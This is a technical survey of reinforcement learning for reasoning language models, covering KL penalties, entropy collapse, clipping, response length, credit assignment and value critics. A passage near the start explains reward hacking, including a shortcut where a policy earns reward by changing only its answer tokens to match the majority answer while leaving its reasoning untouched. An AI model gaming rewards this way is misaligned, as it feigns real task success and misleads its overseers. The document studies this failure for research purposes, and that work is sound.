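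Several methods for scoring reasoning steps start from this formula, but it gives the right credit only if training has reached the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal for some token reward, though that reward need not match the verifier's. Their evidence for credit assignment was qualitative. They inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a summary of a post about a job offer, and the log-ratios of a model trained on preferences singled out the errors. This result is encouraging for factual errors in short summaries, but a long proof is a much harder test.

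### Why many recipes drop the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omitted the KL penalty, arguing that a model learning to write long chains has to move far from where it started. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, also omitted it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the penalty was originally meant to keep the policy near text on which a learned reward model was reliable, which matters less when a program checks the answer. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for the reference model.

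Verifiers make mistakes too, but the penalty is a weak defence against them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that it limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. The penalty keeps reward hacking rare only if hacking is already rare under the reference policy and the trained policy stays close to it. The penalty can even favour a bad shortcut. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes one in training that rewards agreement with the majority answer. Each altered token adds to the penalty, so the policy can earn the reward with the smallest penalty by changing only the few answer tokens and not the reasoning.

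Results without the penalty are mixed. *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B without it to 50% on AIME 2024, in half as many steps as DeepSeek's version of the same model, which scored 47%. However, its step-by-step comparison covers the other changes in the recipe but not the removal of the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model without the penalty, training collapsed partway through with GRPO, RLOO and a related method. A penalty on drift from the *previous* policy, instead of the original one, kept GRPO stable. None of these runs used the original penalty, so they don't show whether it would have prevented the collapse.

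Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that more directly in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024 peaked, then continued with penalties of different strengths, using the peak model as the reference. Without a penalty, the score fell at once, although the training reward kept rising. Values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. At $\beta = 1$ the score stopped falling, but the model also stopped improving. DeepSeek-R1 used $\beta = 0.001$. At that value the formula would multiply the odds of success by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty can do little more than slow the drift.

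Huang and colleagues attribute the decline to the direction of the KL divergence. It penalises responses that the reference would rarely write, but penalises the policy only slightly for abandoning responses that the reference would often write. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two methods and the policy drops one of them, the divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, which gives a penalty of 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$. They prevented the decline in their experiments by adding a correct rollout from the reference policy to each training group.

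### Why randomness falls

Researchers measure the randomness of a policy by its entropy, which at a prefix $s$ is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s).$$

An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a 99:1 choice has 0.056. Training logs usually show the average entropy over all positions.

Some fall in entropy is a normal result of learning. When the policy in the two-strategy example goes from choosing A 50% of the time to 90%, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.69 to 0.33. A fall in entropy becomes a problem when it leaves the rollouts in a group nearly identical and with equal rewards, because the model then learns nothing from them.

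Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the fall to a covariance. For a small update that changes the network's scores for the tokens by $\Delta z$,

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a \mid s),\ \Delta z(a)\big).$$

Raising the probability of a token that is already likely narrows the distribution, while raising that of a rare token broadens it. Policy gradients raise the probability of tokens with high advantages, so entropy falls when those tokens are already likely, as they usually are in a pretrained model. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) found that the model consistently gave higher likelihoods to rollouts with positive advantages than to those with negative ones.

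Cui and colleagues trained models from four families with no KL penalty and fitted a simple curve to the results:

$$\text{performance} = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the run. The curve predicts a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero, and Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains performance by losing entropy. In a summary of the paper, Ericsson (2025) reports that after about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

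A curve relating entropy to performance may fit many runs, but that doesn't show that keeping entropy high would raise a model's maximum performance. Entropy and errors both fall as a model learns, so they would be correlated even if neither limited the other.

### Asymmetric clipping and its tests

*DAPO*'s remedy changes PPO's clipping. With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains the rare tokens that would keep the policy varied. *DAPO* raised this limit to 1.28 but kept the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens to zero. Clip-Higher, as this change is called, kept entropy up and raised the AIME score from 36% to 38%. *DAPO*'s largest gain, from 42% to 50%, came with dynamic sampling, which replaces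 problems whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens with the highest covariance, either by removing them from the update (Clip-Cov) or by putting a KL penalty on them alone (KL-Cov). The results for Qwen2.5-32B appear in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of a widely used training library:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
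|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-Higher | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

All three remedies helped greatly on the competition problems, but Clip-Higher lowered the score on the easier MATH-500 by seven points. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it also lowered the AIME 2024 score from 21.2% to 18.1%.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that both clipping limits shift entropy even when the rewards are random. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) notes that Clip-Higher has no effect in strictly on-policy training, because every probability ratio is then 1. In the practical report *What Broke & Why* (2026), Clip-Higher clearly delayed entropy collapse but didn't prevent it.

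Rounding may partly explain the inconsistent results. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that common software rounds log-probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format before computing the ratios, which biases the ratios upward. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower one too late, the opposite of what DAPO is designed to do. In one setting, DAPO's entropy collapsed until they fixed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, after which it rose rapidly. Software faults may therefore have caused some of the reported collapses.

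In these experiments, models that kept more entropy throughout training also scored higher on new tasks. GRPO removed nearly 90% of one model's entropy, and that model learned a second task poorly. The relation was stronger for tool use on AppWorld than for competition mathematics. Yet with the precision fixed, the best AppWorld scores came from plain on-policy RLOO, with no special control of entropy.

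*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against using average entropy as a target. It compares six methods for training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, and the ranking by entropy didn't match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 61% and 71% on MATH-500. At the end of training, failed rollouts had higher average entropy per token than successful ones in all 12 models plotted. If the average were 0.4 in failures and 0.2 in successes, raising the success rate from 0.3 to 0.7 would lower the overall average from 0.34 to 0.26 without making correct answers less varied.

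They ran each method only once per model size, so small differences between methods mean little. All their tasks were also mathematical, and Petrenko and colleagues had found the weaker relation in mathematics. Entropy probably matters more when the model has to discover behaviour it rarely shows at the start. Low entropy has another drawback. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well.

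### Why chains grow

An outcome reward without discounting does not penalise length. Suppose a model has reached an answer that is right with probability 0.7, and that 2,000 more tokens of checking would fix a third of its errors without making any correct answer wrong. Checking would raise the probability of success to 0.8, an advantage of 0.1 over stopping, and the advantage would be the same if the check took 20,000 tokens. Training therefore favours any continuation that raises the probability of success, however slightly, up to the length limit.

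GRPO's division by response length adds to the growth, and *DAPO* reports that the division let gibberish and repetition build up in long responses. But when Liu and colleagues removed clipping from a plain policy gradient, responses shrank to trivial outputs that earned the reward for correct formatting without any reasoning.

### Putting a price on tokens

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty $c$ for each token. The 2,000-token check is then worth making only if $2{,}000\,c < 0.1$, so the model should check when $c = 0.00002$ and stop when $c = 0.0001$. Discounting has a similar effect. With $\gamma = 0.99999$, checking is worth $0.8 \times 0.98 = 0.78$ and stopping 0.7, but with $\gamma = 0.9999$ checking is worth only 0.66.

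A per-token penalty and a discount have different effects on hard problems. Suppose 10,000 tokens of work would give a 5% chance of success, and giving up at once gives none. With a penalty of 0.00002 per token, the attempt loses 0.2 for an expected gain of 0.05, so the best policy is to give up. A discount shrinks the gain but never makes it negative, so the best policy is still to try. On a problem that the model can't solve at all, a discount does nothing to limit length.

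Other methods penalize length only near a limit. *DAPO* applies no penalty up to 16,384 tokens, then one that grows steadily to 1 at 20,480. This replaced a rule that treated every cut-off response as a failure, even when its reasoning was sound. Ignoring cut-off responses had already raised the AIME score from 30% to 36%. *PEAR* (2025) sets no explicit budget and uses entropy as the signal for shortening chains.

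Zhao and colleagues set a hard limit on response length. A response earns 1 if it is correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is the one most likely to produce a correct answer within the limit. They also drop the KL penalty and GRPO's normalisation, which reduces training to fine-tuning the model on its own short, correct answers. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per response over five mathematics benchmarks for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. L1 and LASER are earlier reinforcement learning methods with more elaborate length rewards.

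| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.0%, 10,178 tokens | 73.3%, 8,199 tokens |
| L1 | 57.8%, 2,268 tokens | 67.3%, 2,356 tokens |
| LASER | 59.8%, 4,909 tokens | 72.8%, 3,660 tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | 59.9%, 2,186 tokens | 72.8%, 2,454 tokens |

At least 70% of the original text was therefore unnecessary for this level of accuracy. After training, the models still wrote more on harder problems. The smaller one used 696 tokens on GSM8K's school problems and 3,808 on AIME 2024. These distilled models were wordy before training, so a model that already writes concisely would have less to cut.

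### Budgets and fixed windows

A single limit leaves open how well a model uses the tokens within it. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to judge a chain by its regret over the whole budget. They divide the chain into $k$ blocks and ask how likely the model would be to answer correctly if it had to stop after each one. If that chance is $J_j$ after block $j$, and the best possible policy would have reached $J_j^*$, then

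$$\text{regret} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(J_j^* - J_j\big).$$

Suppose the best possible chance of success is 0.9 throughout. A chain whose chances are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 has a regret of 0.4, while one with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has a regret of 2.3. Both have the same expected outcome reward, because both end at 0.9. To reduce regret, Qu and colleagues add a bonus for each block that raises the chance of success. A model trained this way should be useful at many budgets, including ones longer than those used in training. However, estimating the chances requires extra sampling.

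*The Markovian Thinker*, also from 2025, limits how much text the model can use at once instead of how much it writes. In an ordinary chain, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the computation. With this method, the model reasons in fixed-size windows. When a window fills up, the system starts a new one containing only the question and a short stretch from the end of the old window. Doubling the length then only doubles the computation.

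The state is now the contents of the window rather than the full history. The model loses anything it hasn't written down by the time the window closes, so reinforcement learning has to teach it to record what it will need later. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with 8,000-token windows and a total of 24,000 tokens did at least as well as one trained on unbroken chains of 24,000 tokens.

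## Why one final reward says little about each step

Credit assignment has an exact target, the advantage of each token, but GRPO and its relatives give every token the final reward minus a baseline. If the baseline is the success rate $V(x)$, that shared number splits into three parts at any position $t$:

$$R - V(x) = \underbrace{V(s_t) - V(x)}_{\text{earlier tokens}} + \underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{this token}} + \underbrace{R - V(s_{t+1})}_{\text{later tokens}}.$$

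The contribution of earlier tokens is the same whatever the model writes next, so it acts as a baseline and adds no bias. The contribution of later tokens averages to zero over the possible continuations. The shared final reward is therefore right on average, and Han and Hu use this fact to replace the advantage with the final reward in token-level methods. In a single rollout, however, the contributions of earlier and later tokens usually outweigh that of the current token.

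### How many samples a choice needs

In the two-strategy example, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. The shared signal for choosing A is +0.5 or −0.5 in any one rollout and averages +0.3, the true advantage. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 - 0.09} = 0.4$, so the average of $n$ samples has a standard error of $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. The mean is two standard errors from zero when $n = (2 \times 0.4 / 0.3)^2 \approx 7$.

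Smaller advantages need far more samples. The table assumes a success rate of 0.5 before the choice.

| Advantage of the choice | Standard deviation of the signal | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | about 96 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | about 1,100 |
| 0.005 | 0.50 | about 40,000 |

Most advantages in a long chain have to be small. Each change in value averages to zero given everything before it, so the changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the final reward:

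$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)^2\Big] = p(1-p) \le \tfrac14.$$

Over 10,000 tokens, the root-mean-square advantage is therefore at most 0.005. A few tokens can still matter a great deal, but on average at most 25 tokens per rollout can change the chance of success by 0.1 or more.

Late choices are also hard to sample repeatedly. About half the rollouts in a group begin with strategy A, but a choice 5,000 tokens into a chain usually occurs in only one rollout. Training can therefore average out the noise only to the extent that the network treats similar prefixes alike.

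### Mistakes inside correct answers

When a rollout recovers from a mistake, as rollout D did in the counting problem, the mistake also gets positive credit. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in the positively rewarded rollouts of a 1.7-billion-parameter model during its first 50 GRPO updates. The marked errors covered between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint.

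One rollout on a geometry problem began with broken formulas, Korean text and the stray word "Daisy" before the model restated the problem and solved it. Its advantage of 2.65 means it was the only correct rollout in its group of eight, so the stray text got the largest positive credit GRPO can give in a group of that size.

An error that lowers the chance of success appears in more failed rollouts, so with enough samples training still makes it less likely. For such errors, contamination adds noise but not bias. But if the model always recovers from an error, the error has an advantage of zero, and an outcome reward provides no signal to remove it, however many samples are used.

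TACO, Lou and colleagues' remedy, reduces the positive credit of tokens that were surprising given how certain the model was. It flags a sampled token whose probability is below $0.01\,e^{-H(s)}$, where $H(s)$ is the entropy at that prefix. The threshold is about 1% where the model is almost certain of the next token, and 0.1% where it is choosing evenly among ten tokens. Flagged tokens keep at least a tenth of their positive credit, and negative credit stays the same.

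On four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, TACO's average over eight benchmarks was 2.2 to 3.2 points higher than GRPO's, though it reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of positively rewarded tokens. The smallest model scored 31.7% with TACO but 27.0% when the same share of tokens was picked at random, so it matters which tokens lose credit. But TACO never measures a token's effect on the outcome. Many of the tokens it picks look like accidents of random sampling, and giving those less credit could raise scores even if the credit for actual reasoning steps were no more accurate.

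### When every rollout gets the same reward

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all fail or all succeed. If each of $G$ independent rollouts succeeds with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For 16 rollouts, this probability is 98% at $p = 0.001$ and 44% at $p = 0.95$.

A failed rollout can contain good steps, but finer credit cannot identify them if the policy's success rate on the prompt is exactly zero. The value of the prompt is an average of the values of the prefixes that can follow it, and no value is negative. If the prompt's value is zero, every prefix the policy can reach must also have a value of zero, which makes every advantage zero.

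In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several methods in this situation. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph, which had ten branches of ten nodes each, to a given end point. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never sampled a correct path. Training with Dr. GRPO left the success rate at zero, and so did VinePPO, which estimates the value of each step by sampling continuations. A method that rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts also failed. On a small graph that the model solved about 20% of the time before training, all the methods worked, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO.

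One way to get non-zero step advantages is to judge each step by a different policy's chance of success. Prakash and Buvanesh tried this with two helper models, one that solved about 65% of the large graphs and one that solved about 85%. Between 50% and 60% of the step advantages were then non-zero, but the trained model still never solved the task, and its responses often degenerated into repetition. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model in training.

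Adding easier graphs to the training data worked without any change to the algorithm. Adding graphs with five branches of five nodes was enough, but adding graphs with only two branches failed because the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. Mixing all the available sizes also worked, so a developer doesn't have to guess the right difficulty. The experiments cover one task and one small model, so they are weak evidence about problems that a model solves very rarely, but the argument about values holds for any task when the success rate is exactly zero.

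### How much information one reward carries

Information theory gives another view of the same difficulty. A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is 1 bit at a success rate of 0.5, 0.08 bits at 0.01, and nothing when the result is certain. Locating one decisive error among 10,000 tokens takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits. That requires at least 14 rollouts at a success rate of 0.5 and at least 165 at 0.01, even if every bit were about the location of the error.

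In practice, very little of the reward's one bit of information is about any single choice. In the two-strategy example, the reward carries 0.28 bits about which strategy the model chose. If the two options had advantages of +0.03 and −0.03, it would carry only 0.0026 bits. A written demonstration provides much more information. If a model gives the tokens of a 10,000-token solution a typical probability of 75%, the solution contains about 4,150 bits that the model did not already predict.

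This limit applies to how much information the rewards provide, not to how much the model can improve. Many of the bits in a demonstration may concern wording, while a fraction of a bit about strategy can affect thousands of later answers, because all answers depend on the same parameters. Reinforcement learning also starts from a model with many useful behaviours, and choosing among them may not take much information. The total information from rewards can also be large, since R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have provided up to 5.3 million bits. The limit doesn't apply to feedback that contains more than the reward, such as a tool's error message.

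### Do a few tokens carry most of the credit?

A simple bound rules out many tokens as important choices. Because the advantages at a prefix average to zero over the policy's choices, and values lie between 0 and 1,

$$|A(s,a)| \le 1 - \pi(a \mid s).$$

A token that the model was 99% likely to write can't have changed the chance of success by more than 0.01.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's next-token distribution at over a million positions in its answers to competition problems. At just over half of these positions, the entropy was below 0.01, so the model gave its preferred token a probability of more than 99.8%. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, close to the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. Words such as "however", "since" and "suppose" had some of the highest average entropies, while word endings and fragments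 of formulas had some of the lowest.

They then trained models with DAPO, updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with updating on every token, this raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 points for a model with 32 billion parameters, 3.0 for one with 14 billion and 0.5 for one with 8 billion. Updating only on the other 80% did much worse. This is unsurprising because tokens with a probability near 1 have gradients near zero and so contribute little to the update.

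Good results from training on the high-entropy fifth of tokens are evidence that entropy picks out the right tokens only if a random fifth does worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compared the two on Qwen3-8B-Base. The average score was 34.4% with all tokens, 34.4% with the high-entropy fifth and 33.7% with a random fifth, and these differences are within the variation between runs. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, explain why random subsets can work. Dividing each selected token's contribution by its probability of selection gives an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, and in their experiments half the tokens were enough to match GRPO.

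Lou and colleagues also found almost no gain from the high-entropy method on their 1.7-billion-parameter model, which scored 28.7% with it and 28.6% with GRPO. These results are consistent with the small gain that Wang and colleagues saw at 8 billion parameters, but they don't cover the larger models, where the gains were substantial.

High entropy is an unreliable sign of an important choice. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model dividing probability between "company" and "company's", where either word would do. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly terms like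 "sqrt" and formatting symbols, while words like "Wait" and "Perhaps" appeared among the least probable tokens.

More direct evidence comes from swapping tokens between a model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had Qwen2.5-32B answer AIME 2024 problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' probabilities differed strongly. For one trained version, about 38 substitutions per answer, under 4% of the tokens, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's own level. Putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers brought accuracy back down to 8%. A version trained with DAPO scored 44%. Matching its accuracy took 280 substitutions, and undoing its gain took 173.

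The changed positions only partly overlap with the high-entropy ones. In a sample of 2,048 tokens, *What Broke & Why* found that the 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change in probabilities. But *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO also overturned some of the original model's high-confidence choices.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, got a similar result with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. The base model reached 18.4% when it used the trained model's preferred token at the 4% of positions where the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions affected much more of the answer than the tokens they replaced, since each one changed the prefix for everything that followed, and the average answer nearly doubled in length.

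### What "credit" means

One of those substitutions was the opening word. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright" raised its success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics and helps because of how this model continues after it, so the credit it deserves depends on the model.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment builds this dependence into its definition. The credit for an action $a$ is a contrast with an alternative $a'$:

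$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{with } a) - R(\text{with } a') \;\big|\; \text{same state before the choice},\ a' \sim q,\ \rho\big].$$

Here $q$ is the rule for choosing the alternative, and $\rho$ covers everything after the choice, including which policy continues, for how long, and how the verifier scores the result. In the two-strategy example, the credit for A is +0.3 relative to the policy's average choice (the ordinary advantage) and +0.6 relative to B. If a stronger model takes over after the choice and succeeds 90% of the time with either strategy, the credit is zero. A reported step credit therefore can't be interpreted without knowing both the alternative and the continuation.

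An experimenter can measure the contrast by restoring the state just before the choice, trying both actions, and continuing under the same conditions. Zhang proves that the average difference in results is then an unbiased estimate of the contrast. Records of past runs are weaker evidence. If they leave out something that affected both the action and the result, they may not even show whether the action helped or hurt.

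Zhang's counterexample uses a hidden variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the action always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1. As an illustration, suppose an agent sees which of two servers is running and sends the matching command, but the log omits the server. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

| | Command 1 works on | Command 0 works on | Average effect of sending 1 instead of 0 |
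|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Both servers | Server 0 only | +1/2 |
| World 2 | Server 1 only | Both servers | −1/2 |

The agent always succeeds in both worlds because it never sends the wrong command. No one can use the log to tell the two worlds apart, however many runs it contains.

A plain reasoning chain doesn't have this problem at any single prefix, because the policy's choice depends only on the prefix and the sampler's random draw. Tokens sampled there amount to a randomised experiment, but the same prefix rarely recurs. Pooling different prefixes provides more data but loses the randomisation. For example, "therefore" may be common in successful chains only because models write it after they have found the argument. For this reason, Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and language-model judges as proxies for credit until someone has checked them against actual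 continuations.

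## Estimating the chance of success from a half-finished chain

A token's advantage is the change in value when that token is added to the prefix, so knowing the value of every prefix would let a developer calculate each token's credit by subtraction. Developers can estimate these values by training a critic to predict them, or by running the model from each prefix several times and counting how often it succeeds.

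### Training a critic

PPO trains its critic alongside the policy. The critic predicts a value $\hat V(s_t)$ at every prefix in a rollout, and training reduces the squared difference between that prediction and the rollout's final reward. Every prefix in a successful rollout therefore gets the label 1, even if it contains a mistake. The prediction with the lowest average error is the true value, but the same long prefix almost never appears twice in training, so the critic can learn that value only by generalising across similar prefixes.

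The change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next gives the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t).$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, and the value after the last token counts as zero, so the last error is $R - \hat V(s_T)$. With a perfect critic, the TD error would equal the token's advantage. Critics are not perfect, so PPO usually relies on generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which adds the later errors with shrinking weights:

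$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The developer picks $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a successful chain has four steps, and the critic predicts 0.5 for the prompt and then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 after the first three steps. The estimated advantages are:

| Step | TD error ($\lambda = 0$) | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.31 | +0.50 |
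| 2 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 4 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

At $\lambda = 0$, each step's credit is only the change in the critic's prediction over that step. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, so each step's credit is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that step.

The choice of $\lambda$ trades bias against noise. In the two-strategy example, the true value rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model picks strategy A. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.4 after that choice, $\lambda = 0$ gives A an advantage of −0.1 in every rollout, and averaging over more rollouts won't correct it. At $\lambda = 1$, the wrong prediction cancels out. A then gets an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5 depending on the outcome, and these estimates average to the correct +0.3 but are much noisier. The critic is only a baseline in this case, so its mistakes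 can add noise to the update but can't bias it.

### Why PPO collapsed on long chains

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that soon after standard PPO training began, a reasoning model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell. They traced both problems to two common practices carried over from training on human preferences.

One practice was to initialize the critic from a reward model, which learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's predicted values therefore rise along the chain regardless of its content. Each rise produces a positive TD error, and GAE adds up the errors from each token onward, so early tokens got higher advantages than late ones, which led the policy to produce shorter responses.

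The other habit was to use $\lambda = 0.95$ for the critic's training targets as well as for the policy. The final reward then has a weight of 0.006 in the target for a token 100 positions earlier, and almost zero for a token 1,000 positions earlier. Early in a long chain, the critic therefore learned from its own later predictions and hardly at all from the verifier.

VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO), a repaired version of PPO, first trains the critic on rollouts from a frozen policy until its predictions settle. It then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. Qwen2.5-32B was trained on competition mathematics with each method and tested on AIME. With a context of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, GRPO scored 38.9% and VC-PPO 48.8%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at the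 shorter length with VC-PPO at the longer one. VC-PPO had no clear lead outside mathematics, scoring 48.8% against GRPO's 49.4% on GPQA's science questions.

Yuan and colleagues' test of the policy's $\lambda$ is evidence that the repaired critic had learned something useful about individual steps. The AIME score was 41.3% at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1. Even at 0.99, a token 1,000 positions from the end gets almost nothing directly from the final reward, so most of the chain was trained on the critic's predictions. If those predictions had been random, the two lower settings should have scored worse than $\lambda = 1$. For $\lambda$ below 1, errors in the critic's later predictions also enter the estimate, so their argument that any critic can be used here without adding bias holds only for the prediction that GAE subtracts.

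VAPO, a successor from 2025, keeps a critic and adapts the policy's $\lambda$ to response length. It also uses *DAPO*'s asymmetric clipping and adds a term that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. Wang and colleagues ran it as a baseline for TPPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 32.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 34.6% for plain PPO, and 37.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 37.5%. This comparison comes from a rival team and used training chains of at most 8,192 tokens, so it is a weak test of a method designed for longer ones.

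### A critic that adds up evidence

Wang and colleagues designed TPPO, published in October 2026, after finding that PPO's critic predicted the direction of value changes no better than a coin toss. Taking the logarithm of the Bayes' rule formula for token values turns its multiplication into addition:

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) + \log\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}, \qquad \operatorname{logit} V = \log\frac{V}{1-V}.$$

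At a value of 0.5, the log-odds are 0. A token four times as common among successes as among failures adds $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ to the log-odds, raising the value to 0.8. If the next token is three times as common among failures as among successes, it subtracts $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the value falls to 0.57.

TPPO's critic outputs one number per position, adds up all the numbers so far, and converts the sum to a probability:

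$$\hat V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The only training signal is still the final 1 or 0. Each number affects every later prediction, so training adjusts it using the errors of all those predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the learned numbers are not guaranteed to match the true likelihood ratios.

TPPO beat PPO by 7 to 8 points, and it beat GRPO by 6.2 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 7.4 on the 8-billion-parameter one. With one rollout per problem, where GRPO can't work, TPPO averaged 64.1% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 54.0% for PPO. Both parts of the design mattered. Replacing PPO's squared error with TPPO's cross-entropy loss helped somewhat, while TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

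These are large gains for a critic that was only about 2 points better at predicting direction when both critics evaluated the same fixed policy. The difference was 3.9 to 6.8 points at the later checkpoints of the full training runs, but there each critic evaluated its own policy. The main experiments used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, so it more likely helped by reducing noise. TPPO's predictions were closer to the true values at every position that Wang and colleagues tested on AIME responses, and its updates were smaller.

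They also report that TPPO's estimated advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This is little evidence about credit for individual steps, because at $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $R - \hat V$, which is positive after any success and negative after any failure as long as the prediction lies between 0 and 1. TPPO's predictions always lie in that range, but a standard critic's may not. A critic that predicted 0.5 everywhere would get the sign right as often as TPPO.

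### Restarting from the prefix

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, removed the critic and measured values by sampling. Their method has five stages:

1. Sample eight rollouts per problem, as PPO would.
2. Split each rollout into steps. For competition problems, the breaks come at line ends and punctuation. Formulas stay whole unless a step is longer than 100 characters, in which case it may also be split at a point such as an equals sign.
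3. At each break, feed the prefix back to the current policy, sample $K = 9$ continuations to the end, and take the share that succeed as $\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t)$.
4. Compute the advantage of each step and give it to all the step's tokens:

$$\hat A_{\text{MC}}(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\,\hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_{\text{MC}}(s_t).$$

5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using only the original rollouts, and discard the continuations.

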